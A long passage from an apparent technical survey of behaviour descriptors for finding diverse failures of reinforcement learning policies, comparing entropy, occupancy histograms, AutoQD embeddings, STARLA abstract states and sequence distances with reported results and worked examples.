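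Averaging the entropy over policies hides any disagreement about which action is best. If one policy has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.9), they favour different actions, but the mean entropy is 0.325. The mean is almost the same, 0.347, when one policy is certain of its action and the other is split equally between two. The variance of the observations can reveal the disagreement, but only if the different actions soon lead to visibly different states.

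### What the grid added in four games

To find out whether the grid makes a test suite more diverse, *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* compares the archive with the 2,500 most difficult candidates, chosen without any grid. The 20 evaluation policies ran both suites. The table gives the average number of unique observations per test case:

| Game | 2,500 most difficult | Archive with the grid | Change |
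|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 | 42% more |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 | 15% fewer |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 | 43% more |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 | about 13 times as many |

A search for difficulty alone can go badly, as it did in Space Invaders, where it produced only 2.3 unique observations per test case across 20 policies. The most difficult candidates must have been near-copies of each other, or situations in which every policy lost almost immediately, or both. In Breakout, the grid slightly reduced the variety. Betten and his co-authors suggest that the descriptor may suit this game badly, or that the most difficult candidates were already varied. Breakout is also the simplest of the four games, with three actions and no randomness, so there may be less variety to find.

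The count of unique observations depends partly on the descriptor. Filling cells along the variance axis deliberately adds test cases from which the policies diverge, and these produce more unique observations. If the archive held fewer than 2,500 test cases, that would also raise its average, because a smaller suite contains fewer overlaps. The comparison cannot show that variance and entropy were good choices, since a grid based on almost any two numbers might have removed many of the near-copies.

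The distribution of passes across policies is better evidence. In Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91 per cent of all passes on the 2,500 most difficult candidates, which suggests that most of them posed a similar problem that this policy happened to solve. Passes on the test cases from the archive were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies. In Seaquest, a few policies still accounted for a disproportionate share of passes on the archive's test cases, but the imbalance was greater among the most difficult candidates. In Breakout, passes were spread evenly for both suites.

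This kind of descriptor characterises a test case by how a set of policies behaves on it. That suits a reusable test suite, but it is less suitable for finding the different mistakes of one policy. If the policy under test makes the same mistake from two starts, but the other 14 policies handle the first start in one way and the second in many ways, the two starts land in different cells. Conversely, two different mistakes by the policy under test can share a cell because the other policies behaved similarly. Replacing some of the 14 policies could also move a test case to another cell even if the policy under test hasn't changed.

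### Certainty over a whole run

The entropy in the MinAtar experiments comes from the starting state only. This is reasonable when a failure has to happen within ten steps, but in a landing that lasts 300 steps, the policy's confidence at the start may have little to do with a mistake near the end. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, average the policy's confidence over the whole run instead. Their method, REACT, searches for a small set of starts whose runs give a person a good idea of what a policy does. Its purpose is explanation rather than testing, but the policy stays fixed and the start varies, just as in testing. REACT uses three quantities:

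- Local diversity D is the number of different positions in the run divided by the number of possible positions.
- Certainty C is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.
- Global diversity G is the distance from the run's path to the most similar path in the set, divided by the largest possible distance. To compare two paths, REACT takes each point on either path, finds the nearest point on the other path and averages these distances.

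The score of a run is the global diversity G plus the distance from the run's pair (D, C) to the nearest pair of another run in the set. For example, if a run has the pair (0.10, 0.80) and the nearest other pair is (0.14, 0.77), the distance is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. If G is 0.20, the score is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

The pair (D, C) is in effect a behaviour descriptor, and the distance to the nearest pair is the novelty score with k = 1. Altmann and colleagues regard low certainty as a sign of possible weakness, but a run scores highly for being unlike the others, whether its certainty is unusually low or unusually high. The two numbers also have different ranges. In a grid with 81 free squares, a path of 12 squares has a local diversity of only 0.15. Certainty can range from 0.25 to 1 if the policy has four actions and takes the most likely one, so it will often affect the distance more than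 local diversity does.

The search begins with ten random starts, each with its coordinates written as a string of bits. In every generation it combines parts of good strings, flips single bits, runs the policy from the new starts and keeps the ten with the highest scores. The number of bits affects how evenly the positions are sampled. With four bits for nine possible positions, some come up twice as often as others, while with six bits the difference is at most 14 per cent.

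Altmann and colleagues tried REACT on an empty grid, a grid with holes and FetchReach, a task in which a simulated robot arm moves its gripper to a target. They measured the results by "fidelity", which here is an average of how far the total rewards of the ten runs lie from a mean reward, with more weight on longer runs. Higher fidelity therefore means more varied rewards. The comparison methods were ten random starts and a search that maximised fidelity directly:

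| Task and amount of training | REACT | Random starts | Direct search for fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, 35,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 steps | 2.13 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 steps | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

REACT did well on the two grids and on the barely trained arm. In the empty grid, for instance, random starts sometimes missed the squares from which the agent stood still. But the comparison favours REACT, because the random starts were the ten its search began with. A fairer baseline would draw as many random starts as REACT tries in 40 generations and keep the ten most varied.

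The fully trained arm is the most relevant case for testing, since testers usually work with nearly finished policies. REACT did no better than random starts in this case, although its runs covered visibly more of the space around the arm. The policy reached the target reliably from everywhere, so there were no failures to find and very little difference in certainty between runs. The result shows that certainty separates runs poorly once a policy is highly certain almost everywhere, but it doesn't show how REACT would do on a mature policy with rare failures.

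Altmann and colleagues also ran the search with each quantity on its own. In the grid with holes, certainty alone and local diversity alone each gave a fidelity close to zero. Global diversity alone came close to the full score in that grid, and slightly beat it in the empty grid and on the barely trained arm. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from spreading out the paths, which is easier when the starts are far apart. But the test put certainty at a disadvantage by rewarding only high certainty, which leads to ten confident runs that may all look alike. A behaviour descriptor would be used to collect runs at every level of certainty.

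### Different mistakes with the same confidence

Entropy and certainty are not the only ways to turn action probabilities into a number. *IxDRL* includes a measure called riskiness, which is 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely action. The measures can disagree about which of two policies is more decided:

| Probabilities of three actions | Entropy (nats) | Highest probability | Riskiness |
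|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.325 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.040 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.33 | −1 |

A policy with action probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is less decisive than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0) when measured by entropy, but more decisive when measured by riskiness, because its most likely action has a clear lead over the others. REACT's certainty is the same for both if each policy takes its most likely action.

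All of these measures ignore which action the policy prefers. Suppose a lander approaches the ground too fast, and the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to firing the main engine. It does nothing and crashes. From another start, the policy gives 0.9 to firing the left engine and 0.1 to doing nothing, and the craft rolls over. The entropy is 0.325 nats in both cases, so both failures fall in the same cell, however finely a grid divides the entropy range. If their total rewards are −150 and −180, MAP-Elites keeps only the run with −180, and the developer sees only one of the two mistakes. Adding a second number to the descriptor helps only if that number differs between the two runs.

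Entropy can also separate failures of the same kind. If the lander brakes too late in the same way from three starts where the entropy is 0.20, 0.33 and 0.45, the failures fall into three cells and look like three kinds of behaviour.

A high value does not necessarily mean that the policy is confused. A robot arm may be able to pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out that the variance of a policy's actions is a poor measure of uncertainty in such cases, because two good options that are far apart produce a large variance. Its method therefore uses the entropy of sampled actions, which depends on how many distinct options there are and not on how far apart they are. However, a policy that chooses evenly between two good options still has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as one that chooses evenly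 between two bad options. The variance of observations between policies has the same weakness, since 15 policies may产生 different observations when there are many good ways to play.

A policy can also be confident and wrong. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) examines this in language models that solve reasoning problems, where each action is the choice of the next piece of text. The model was restarted partway through finished answers, at points of either high entropy or low entropy, where it was confident. Wrong answers tended to stay wrong when the model restarted from a low-entropy point. Correct answers were much less likely to succeed again from high-entropy points than from low-entropy ones.

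If control policies behave in the same way, the spread of repeated runs and the entropy would give much of the same information, because the policy would fail or succeed consistently where it is confident and vary where it is undecided. Using both in one descriptor would then leave much of the grid empty. The confident, repeatable failures, which are probably the most useful to a developer, would crowd into the corner where both values are low.

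### What the tester needs access to

The methods differ in what they require, and a tester may have to choose by what is available:

| Descriptor | Runs per test case | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated runs | several, with one policy | randomness in the environment or the policy, and a way to return to the same start |
| Variance of observations | one for each policy | several good policies for the same task, and their recorded observations |
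| Entropy in the starting state | none | the action probabilities of each policy |
| REACT's local diversity and certainty | one | action probabilities, and a rule that extracts a position from each state |

Repeated runs require the least access to the policy, since the tester can treat it as a black box and observe only what happens. Comparing policies also works with black boxes, but a tester who receives a single finished policy from a supplier has nothing to compare it with. Training 14 more for comparison requires the simulator, the reward function and considerable computing time.

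Entropy in the starting state takes the least computation, because the tester can calculate it without running the test case. Two policies with the same action probabilities in that state therefore get the same value, whatever they do afterwards. Strictly speaking, this entropy describes the policy's confidence at the start rather than its behaviour.

Some policies don't output action probabilities. For instance, a policy may compute a value for each action and choose the action with the highest value. A tester can convert the values into probabilities, but the resulting entropy depends on a scaling factor the tester has to choose. Policies with continuous actions, such as motor speeds, often output a probability density instead. The entropy of a density can be negative and changes with the units. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about −0.88 nats, and expressing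 the same speeds in units a tenth as large raises it to about 1.42. A density can also exceed 1, so REACT's certainty is no longer an average of probabilities between 0 and 1.

*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with these differences by computing only the measures for which the training algorithm supplies data. One of them is the value the agent expects from each state, rescaled so that the lowest value across all recorded runs becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. This scaling works well for comparing runs after a test campaign, but a QD search needs a fixed scale, so the tester would have to set the limits in advance.

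## Descriptors from the states and actions a run visits

Entropy and certainty measure how strongly a policy favoured its actions, but not which actions it took or in which states. A tester can describe a run by the states it visited and the actions the policy chose there. Every reinforcement learning task has states and actions, so the tester doesn't need to list relevant features. However, it is difficult to compress this record enough for similar runs to share a cell.

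### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state-action pair. For runs of N steps, Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, define it as

μ(s, a) = E[ (number of steps t with sₜ = s and aₜ = a) / N ]

The expectation E averages over the starting states, the randomness of the environment and any random choices by the policy. The shares add up to 1.

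Suppose a lander has two states, high and low, and two actions, wait and fire. It spends 40 per cent of its time high and waiting, 10 per cent high and firing, 20 per cent low and waiting, and 30 per cent low and firing. Its policy is therefore to fire in 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 20 per cent of steps when high and 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 60 per cent of steps when low.

The same calculation works in general. A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on the time. For such a policy, the occupancy measure determines the action probabilities:

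π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / [ μ(s, a₁) + … + μ(s, a_K) ]

The share μ(s, a) equals the time spent in s multiplied by π(a|s), so dividing μ(s, a) by the time spent in s gives π(a|s). Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure therefore choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they reach. The division is undefined for states that a policy never reaches, because the time spent there is zero.

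The theorem also has a converse, which says which sets of shares can come from a policy. It is easiest to state for a discounted occupancy measure, which weights step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ. The time spent in a state must equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Any non-negative μ that satisfies this condition for every state is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. Feiden and Garcke print the condition without the factors 1 − γ and γ. Shares that add up to 1 cannot satisfy that version, since summing it over all states gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The formula for recovering the policy is still correct.

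The occupancy measure also determines the average total reward, which is N times the sum of μ(s, a)R(s, a). Two runs of equal length that spend the same share of their steps on each state-action pair therefore have the same total reward. MAP-Elites keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell, which only has an effect because practical descriptors put runs with different shares in the same cell.

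### Counting visits in bins

In most tasks the states are continuous and a run rarely visits the same one twice, so the shares have to be taken over regions of states. Gomes and Christensen (2013) did this for groups of robots in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*. They rounded each sensor and motor value to one of a few levels and counted how long a group spent in each combination. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bipedal Walker has 24 state variables and four motor speeds, so even two levels for each would give 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations.

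Feiden and Garcke avoid this growth by fixing the number of regions in advance:

1. Squeeze every state variable into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh.
2. Spread 501 centres over the space of states and actions. Each state-action pair belongs to the bin of its nearest centre. Mathematicians call such a division a Voronoi tessellation.
3. Run the policy once, count the steps in each bin and divide by the length of the run. The result is a histogram of 501 numbers that add up to 1.
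4. Draw 1,001 histograms at random to serve as centres of the archive's cells, and put the run in the cell with the nearest centre.

For step 4 they use a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1, which makes every histogram equally likely. With only four bins, a 200-step run might spend 100, 60, 40 and 0 steps in them, which gives the histogram (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). Its distance from a centre at (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, and from one at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) it is about 0.58, so the run goes into the first centre's cell.

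With 501 bins, random centres spread their shares over far more regions than real runs do. The shares in a typical centre average about 0.002, and the largest is only about 0.014. In preliminary experiments by Gomes and Christensen, robots spent 99 per cent of the time in 10 per cent of the states they visited. The nearest centre will usually be one with large shares in the run's busiest bins, and bins with few visits will rarely affect the choice.

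The distance between histograms also ignores how far apart the bins are. If one run stays in one bin and a second stays in another, their histograms are √2 apart, whether the bins are neighbours or at opposite ends of the space. Feiden and Garcke suggest the earth mover's distance as an improvement. It measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to match the other.

Feiden and Garcke tested the descriptor on four tasks in which a search easily gets stuck. In Walker 2D, a two-legged robot has to walk instead of standing still or falling forwards. In Point-Maze, a particle has to get round two walls. Ant-Trap and Ant-Maze use a four-legged robot that has to avoid a U-shaped obstacle or find its way through a maze. Each method had ten attempts per task, and the table shows how many of them produced at least one policy that solved it:

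| Descriptor | Walker 2D | Point-Maze | Ant-Trap | Ant-Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy histogram | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Hand-designed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten snapshots of the state | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| AURORA, which compresses states with a neural network | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Random cell | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| No archive (PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The hand-designed descriptor was the final position in the mazes and the trap, and the share of time each foot touched the ground in Walker 2D. The random baseline is the most informative because it assigns each policy to an arbitrary cell, so it has an archive but no description of behaviour. It solved Walker 2D and Ant-Trap every time, so success on these two tasks is weak evidence for a descriptor, although the occupancy histogram scored significantly higher in Ant-Trap. In Ant-Maze, the success counts were 8 and 5, but the scores did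 not differ significantly. The main evidence for the occupancy histogram is therefore from Point-Maze, which it solved ten times and the random baseline solved twice.

A particle's state consists of little more than its position, so 501 bins can probably divide it finely. For Bipedal Walker, the same 501 bins would have to cover 28 dimensions, and a trained policy's normal walk might stay within a few bins. The tanh function loses further detail because it turns 3 into 0.995 and 30 into almost exactly 1, which makes large values nearly indistinguishable. Feiden and Garcke accept this because they want a method that works without adjustment, although they expect that limits suited to each task would do better.

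They judged each archive by its best policy, not by the variety of its contents, because the cells of different descriptors are not comparable. In Point-Maze the occupancy archive filled only 13.8 per cent of its cells, which was enough to find a way through the maze. But a tester who wants many kinds of failure would need to know how different the 138 stored solutions were.

### Random features instead of bins

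Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, compare occupancy measures without cutting the space into bins. They join the state and the action into one vector z and compute D random features from it:

φ(z) = √(2/D) · ( cos(w₁·z + b₁), …, cos(w_D·z + b_D) )

The method draws the vectors wᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ and the offsets bᵢ evenly between 0 and 2π, and then keeps them fixed. A single feature means nothing by itself. Together, however, the features measure similarity, because the product φ(z)·φ(z′) is approximately

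κ(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width σ sets how far apart two pairs must be to count as different.

The embedding of a policy is the discounted average of these features along its runs:

ψ = (1 − γ) · [ φ(z₀) + γφ(z₁) + γ²φ(z₂) + … ], averaged over n runs

The distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only if they are identical. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the probability that the approximation error exceeds any given size falls exponentially as the numbers of runs and features grow. The number of features needs to grow only in proportion to the number of state and action variables.

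For two very long runs that each stay at a single state-action pair, the discrepancy is about 0.10 if the pairs are 0.1σ apart, 0.89 if they are σ apart, and 1.41 (close to the maximum of √2) if they are 3σ apart. Small differences between runs therefore give small distances, whereas two such runs in neighbouring bins would already be at the maximum distance under a bin-based descriptor.

AutoQD uses 100 features, which are still too many for a grid. It reduces them to four with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. This step gives more weight to policies with higher rewards. AutoQD then scales each direction so that the middle 90 per cent of values lie between −1 and 1. It recalculates the directions five times during a search of 500 rounds, as the archive fills. The random features need no data, but the four directions depend on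 recorded runs, so the final descriptor is partly learned.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with several methods on six simulated robots, using three random seeds. One of them ran the same search algorithm with hand-designed descriptors. The QD score in the table adds up the rewards of the best policies in each cell of a hand-designed grid. The effective number estimates how many clearly different policies the archive contains:

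| Task | QD score (10,000s), AutoQD | QD score (10,000s), hand-designed | Effective number, AutoQD | Effective number, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 72.4 | 39.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |

Surprisingly, AutoQD did better on the hand-designed grid than the search that used hand-designed descriptors, probably in part because its archive was larger. Every archive had ten cells per dimension, so AutoQD's four-number descriptor gave it room for 10,000 policies, while describing a two-legged robot by the contact of each foot gave room for only 100. On BipedalWalker, AutoQD's policies filled 332 cells of the evaluation grid, compared with 89 for the other search. The effective number depends less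 on archive size, but it is calculated by comparing policies on random features of the same type as AutoQD's, although from a separate and larger set.

AutoQD's typical failure was to collect too many similar movements. On HalfCheetah it collected many policies that slid along the ground with small leg movements. On Walker2d it concentrated on movements of the lowest joints and missed gaits in which the robot lifts its whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search found these stable movements early, and that the four directions then mostly captured variations of them. The same could happen in testing. If 95 per cent of a policy's runs are ordinary walks, the directions of greatest variation may describe differences between ordinary walks rather than between falls.

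Most early failures would also have embeddings close together, however different the failures were, because shorter runs have a smaller total weight. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1 only if a run never ends. With AutoQD's discount factor of 0.999, they add up to 0.63 for a run of 1,000 steps and to 0.05 for a run of 50. Two robots that fall after 50 steps, one forwards and one backwards, can therefore have embeddings at most about 0.07 apart, while two 1,000-step runs can be 0.89 apart. A tester could prevent this by dividing each embedding by the sum of its weights.

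### What changes when the policy is fixed

Feiden and Garcke, like Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, evaluated their descriptor on finding new policies, and neither study searched for the failures of one trained policy. The theorem that motivates both descriptors guarantees that different stationary policies have different occupancy measures, so it is less useful in testing, where there is only one policy. If that policy always takes the same action in the same state, the actions add no information to an exact record of the states visited.

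A more suitable quantity for testing is the successor measure, which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* defines as the discounted time that a policy will spend in any set of states X, given where it starts and its first action. For a policy that always acts in the same way, the first action follows from the starting state s₀, and the measure becomes

M(X | s₀) = P(s₀ ∈ X) + γP(s₁ ∈ X) + γ²P(s₂ ∈ X) + …

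In testing, differences in occupancy therefore come from the start, from other features of the environment such as the terrain, and from chance.

Some of these differences are irrelevant to the tester. Suppose a lander begins with a push to the left in one run and to the right in another, and brakes too late both times. If each run lasts 300 steps and only the last 50 pass through the same bins, the two histograms overlap by only a sixth, and the search will probably treat the same mistake as two kinds of behaviour. Counting only the steps shortly before the failure would reduce the effect of the start, but would also miss the policy's earlier mistakes.

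If the simulator's randomness is fixed, as in the 2024 experiments by Mazouni and colleagues, one run gives the exact shares for its test case. Otherwise the tester has to average several runs. Feiden and Garcke see an advantage for their descriptor here, because a histogram averaged over runs still has a clear meaning, while an average final position may be a place where no run ended. But averaging can hide differences between runs. A craft that drifts left in half of its runs and right in the other half has the same average histogram as one that spends half of every run on each side.

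Hedayatian and Nikolaidis measured how much chance affects AutoQD's descriptor. They took up to 100 policies from each of four archives, ran every policy 32 times, computed a descriptor for each run and scaled the values to between 0 and 1. In most of the six tasks, the variance across a policy's 32 runs was often several orders of magnitude lower for AutoQD than for the hand-designed descriptors or two versions of AURORA. On BipedalWalker, the number of runs used for each estimate made little difference. With 2, 5 and 10 runs, the QD score was 59,900, 60,900 and 61,200, and the effective number of policies was 10.4, 12.2 and 12.5.

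This stability helps to tell policies apart, but a tester compares runs of one policy. If the descriptor barely responds to differences between those runs, most test cases will share a few cells. Recalculating the four directions from runs of the policy under test would spread the test cases out again. It would also magnify random variation, so the low variances measured across many policies might not carry over. Running each test case many times and comparing the variance within test cases with the variance between them could show whether they do.

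Occupancy has had mixed results as a measure of diversity, even in training. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a paper on automated testing of the ice hockey game NHL 26, mentions earlier findings that DOMiNO, a training method based on state-action occupancy, fails to learn diverse behaviours in complex domains. Its own method trains agents to find different ways of playing and distinguishes them by their final state.

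### Grouping states by the policy's own estimates

STARLA, by contrast, is a method for testing a trained policy. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, group states by what the agent expects to happen next instead of by their position in space. Many agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the total future reward they expect after taking action a in state s. STARLA divides each value by a step size d and rounds up. Two states belong to the same abstract state if the rounded values agree for every action:

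⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for all a

In Cart Pole, the policy can push the cart left or right. With d = 1, states with the values (41.2, 43.7) and (41.9, 43.1) both become (42, 44). A third state with (42.1, 43.1) becomes (43, 44), although its values are very close to those of the second. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that a test can treat states with equal values as the same because they look the same to the agent. They also write that the agent takes the same action in all states of a group, but rounding can group states in which it takes different actions. The values (41.2, 41.8) and (41.8, 41.2) both become (42, 42), yet the agent pushes right in the first case and left in the second.

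STARLA describes a run by a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each abstract state, which is 1 if the run visited that state at least once. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns from recorded runs which lists are associated with faults. In Cart Pole, a run is faulty if the cart leaves the track. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, a run is faulty if the car crosses the left border.

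The step size matters a great deal. An earlier version of the paper, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reports how accurately the random forest classified runs that it had not seen in training:

| Task | Step size d | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| Cart Pole | 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 134 | 84% |
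| Cart Pole | 100 | 4 | 77% |
| Mountain Car | 0.005 | 256,826 | 79% |
| Mountain Car | 0.5 | 83,887 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 500 | 93 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 9 | 93% |

With small steps, almost every state forms its own group and the random forest cannot generalise, while large steps merge states that should stay separate. Most runs had no fault, so always predicting "no fault" would be right for about 65 per cent of the recorded runs in Cart Pole and 80 per cent in Mountain Car. The finest grouping in Mountain Car was therefore no better than this rule.

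The Mountain Car figures also suggest that the agent's estimates were far from the true rewards. A run lasts at most 200 steps and loses one point per step, but getting nine groups at a step size of 10,000 requires the values for at least one of the three actions to span more than 10,000 points. The grouping still worked, presumably because the values only need to be consistent, even if they are wrong.

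The random forest receives the list of abstract states for the whole run, including the last ones before the border, so its high accuracy may come only from signs that the cart was about to leave the track. This accuracy therefore does not show that the abstract states explain why a run failed. *SMARLA* (2023), a later method that uses the same grouping, addresses a harder problem because it monitors a running agent and predicts a violation from only the abstract states visited so far.

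STARLA guides a genetic search towards runs with a high predicted probability of a fault, low reward and low certainty about the actions. The search combines parts of two runs that pass through the same abstract state, and alters single states. With the same number of executed runs, it found an average of 2,367 faulty runs in Cart Pole, against 1,789 for random testing, and 466 against 390 in Mountain Car. This comparison leaves out the runs that STARLA started from. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted them, the lead fell from 32 to 25 per cent in Cart Pole and from 19 to 11 per cent in Mountain Car. Some of the faults may also be artificial, because when the agent departed from a combined run during the final check, the researchers replaced the state it observed with the one from that run, which was usually very similar.

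These numbers are counts of faults, not of kinds of fault, so they do not show whether abstract states make a good behaviour descriptor. The most relevant evidence is a set of rules that the researchers extracted with decision trees. One rule for Cart Pole predicts a fault if a run visits two abstract states and never visits a third. In the first two, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent has to push the cart off the track to keep the pole from falling. In the third, the cart is further from the border and the pole is nearly upright. A developer can understand this description, although nobody chose its features by hand. But to produce it, someone had to analyse the positions, speeds and angles behind each abstract state.

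Using the lists in a quality diversity search would raise two difficulties. A list of 1,035 entries is too long for a grid, so the search would have to compare runs by distance, for example by the number of entries in which they differ. STARLA also ignores abstract states that did not occur in its training data, so a search for new kinds of failure would miss some of the most unusual parts of a run. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) reports an average of 209 such states in Cart Pole, compared with 1,035 known ones.

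STARLA also needs more access than a method that only records states and actions. The tester must be able to read the agent's value for every action in every state, which a policy that outputs only action probabilities does not provide. The grouping also works only for a finite set of actions, not for continuous ones such as motor speeds. Even when the values are available, grouping states by them can merge different mistakes. For example, if no action can save a lander that is falling too fast or one that is about to tip over, the values for both may all be close to the crash penalty. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that states in the same group were physically similar, but they checked only the groups that appeared in their rules.

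### Order and brief events

Like the mean hull angle in Bipedal Walker, an occupancy histogram discards the order of events. A robot that limps for 100 steps and then walks normally for 300 can get the same histogram as one that walks normally for 300 steps and then limps for 100, although the first recovers and the second gets worse. In principle, one could recover the order from the exact states if the environment and policy were both deterministic, because each state would then have only one possible successor, but binning and averaging remove the information needed to do so.

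How much the order of states matters depends on the descriptor's purpose. Gomes and Christensen describe an earlier experiment with a ball-collecting robot in which state counts did much worse than a measure that compared sensor and motor values moment by moment. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that sequences of abstract states predicted faults only slightly better than unordered lists. But predicting whether a run fails is easier than distinguishing how it fails, so order could still matter for fault diversity.

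Losing brief events is more serious for testing, because a failure can depend on a few steps. If a lander fires the wrong engine for 3 of 300 steps, at most 1 per cent of its histogram moves to other bins, and the distance from an otherwise identical run is about 0.014. A harmless change in the starting conditions that affects 30 steps can produce a distance ten times as large. The filter that Gomes and Christensen used to save memory would delete the mistake, because it drops every state that takes up no more than 1 per cent of the time.

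Recording only whether a run visited a region, as STARLA does, keeps brief events but loses their duration, so a robot that stumbles once and a robot that stumbles throughout the run can look the same. It also gives harmless rare states as much weight as decisive ones. *SMARLA* lets testers choose between presence and frequency for each abstract state, and a tester could record both, though the descriptor would be longer. Testers also use presence alone to measure whole test suites. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes State-Action Coverage, the ratio of different state-action pairs that the tests reach to all possible pairs.

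## Measuring how unusual a run is without a fixed behaviour space

Bins and abstract states discard the order of events. Comparing two recorded runs step by step preserves that order and gives a distance between the runs instead of a position for each in a behaviour space. A run that is far from every earlier run is unusual. Some testing methods skip the pairwise comparisons and compute a single score for how unusual a run is.

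### Distances between recorded sequences

Generic distances of this kind come from evolutionary robotics, where researchers develop robot controllers by repeated selection and mutation. The researchers wanted varied behaviour so that the population of controllers would not get stuck on one poor solution.

The simplest measure is the Hamming distance. It converts every sensor and motor value at every step to a 0 or a 1 and computes the fraction of entries that differ between two runs. A robot with four sensors and two motors produces 1,800 entries in 300 steps, so two runs that differ in 450 entries have a distance of 450/1,800 = 0.25. The distance is very sensitive to timing. If a robot raises its left leg on even steps in one run and on odd steps in another, the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 differ in every entry, although the walk is the same.

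Gomez (2009), in *Sustaining Diversity Using Behavioral Information Distance*, used the normalised compression distance, which tolerates such shifts better:

NCD(x, y) = [ C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the size of sequence x after file compression, and C(xy) is the size of both sequences compressed together. Suppose x compresses to 200 bytes and y to 220. If they share many patterns and compress to 260 bytes together, the distance is (260 − 200)/220 ≈ 0.27. If they share nothing and need 420 bytes, the distance is 1. The method requires rounding values to a small set of symbols, and compressors find few patterns in short sequences.

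In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, Mouret and Doncieux (2012) compared generic and task-specific distances on three robot tasks. The generic Hamming distance worked at least as well as those designed for each task. But they judged a distance by whether it helped evolution find good controllers, not by whether it separated the failures of one trained policy.

Both distances require a comparison with every stored run, so the work grows as testing goes on. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) reports timings of a simple version for a driving policy whose runs consisted of 100 states with 17 numbers each. Comparing one new run against 100 stored runs took 5 seconds, against 1,000 took 54 seconds, and against 3,000 took 157 seconds. These times seem high for a plain Euclidean distance, since 1,000 comparisons need only 1.7 million subtractions, which a computer can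 do in well under a second. A more efficient program might make direct comparison practical for a few thousand runs.

### MDPFuzz and the probability of a sequence

MDPFuzz avoids the growing cost by estimating how likely a new sequence of states is, given all the sequences so far. A low probability density means that the run is unusual. Estimating a density over 1,700 numbers at once would be hopeless, so Pang and colleagues use the Markov property: the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the run got there. The density of a whole run then splits into factors:

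p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) · [ p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) ] · [ p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) ] · … · [ p(s_M₋₁, s_M)/p(s_M₋₁) ]

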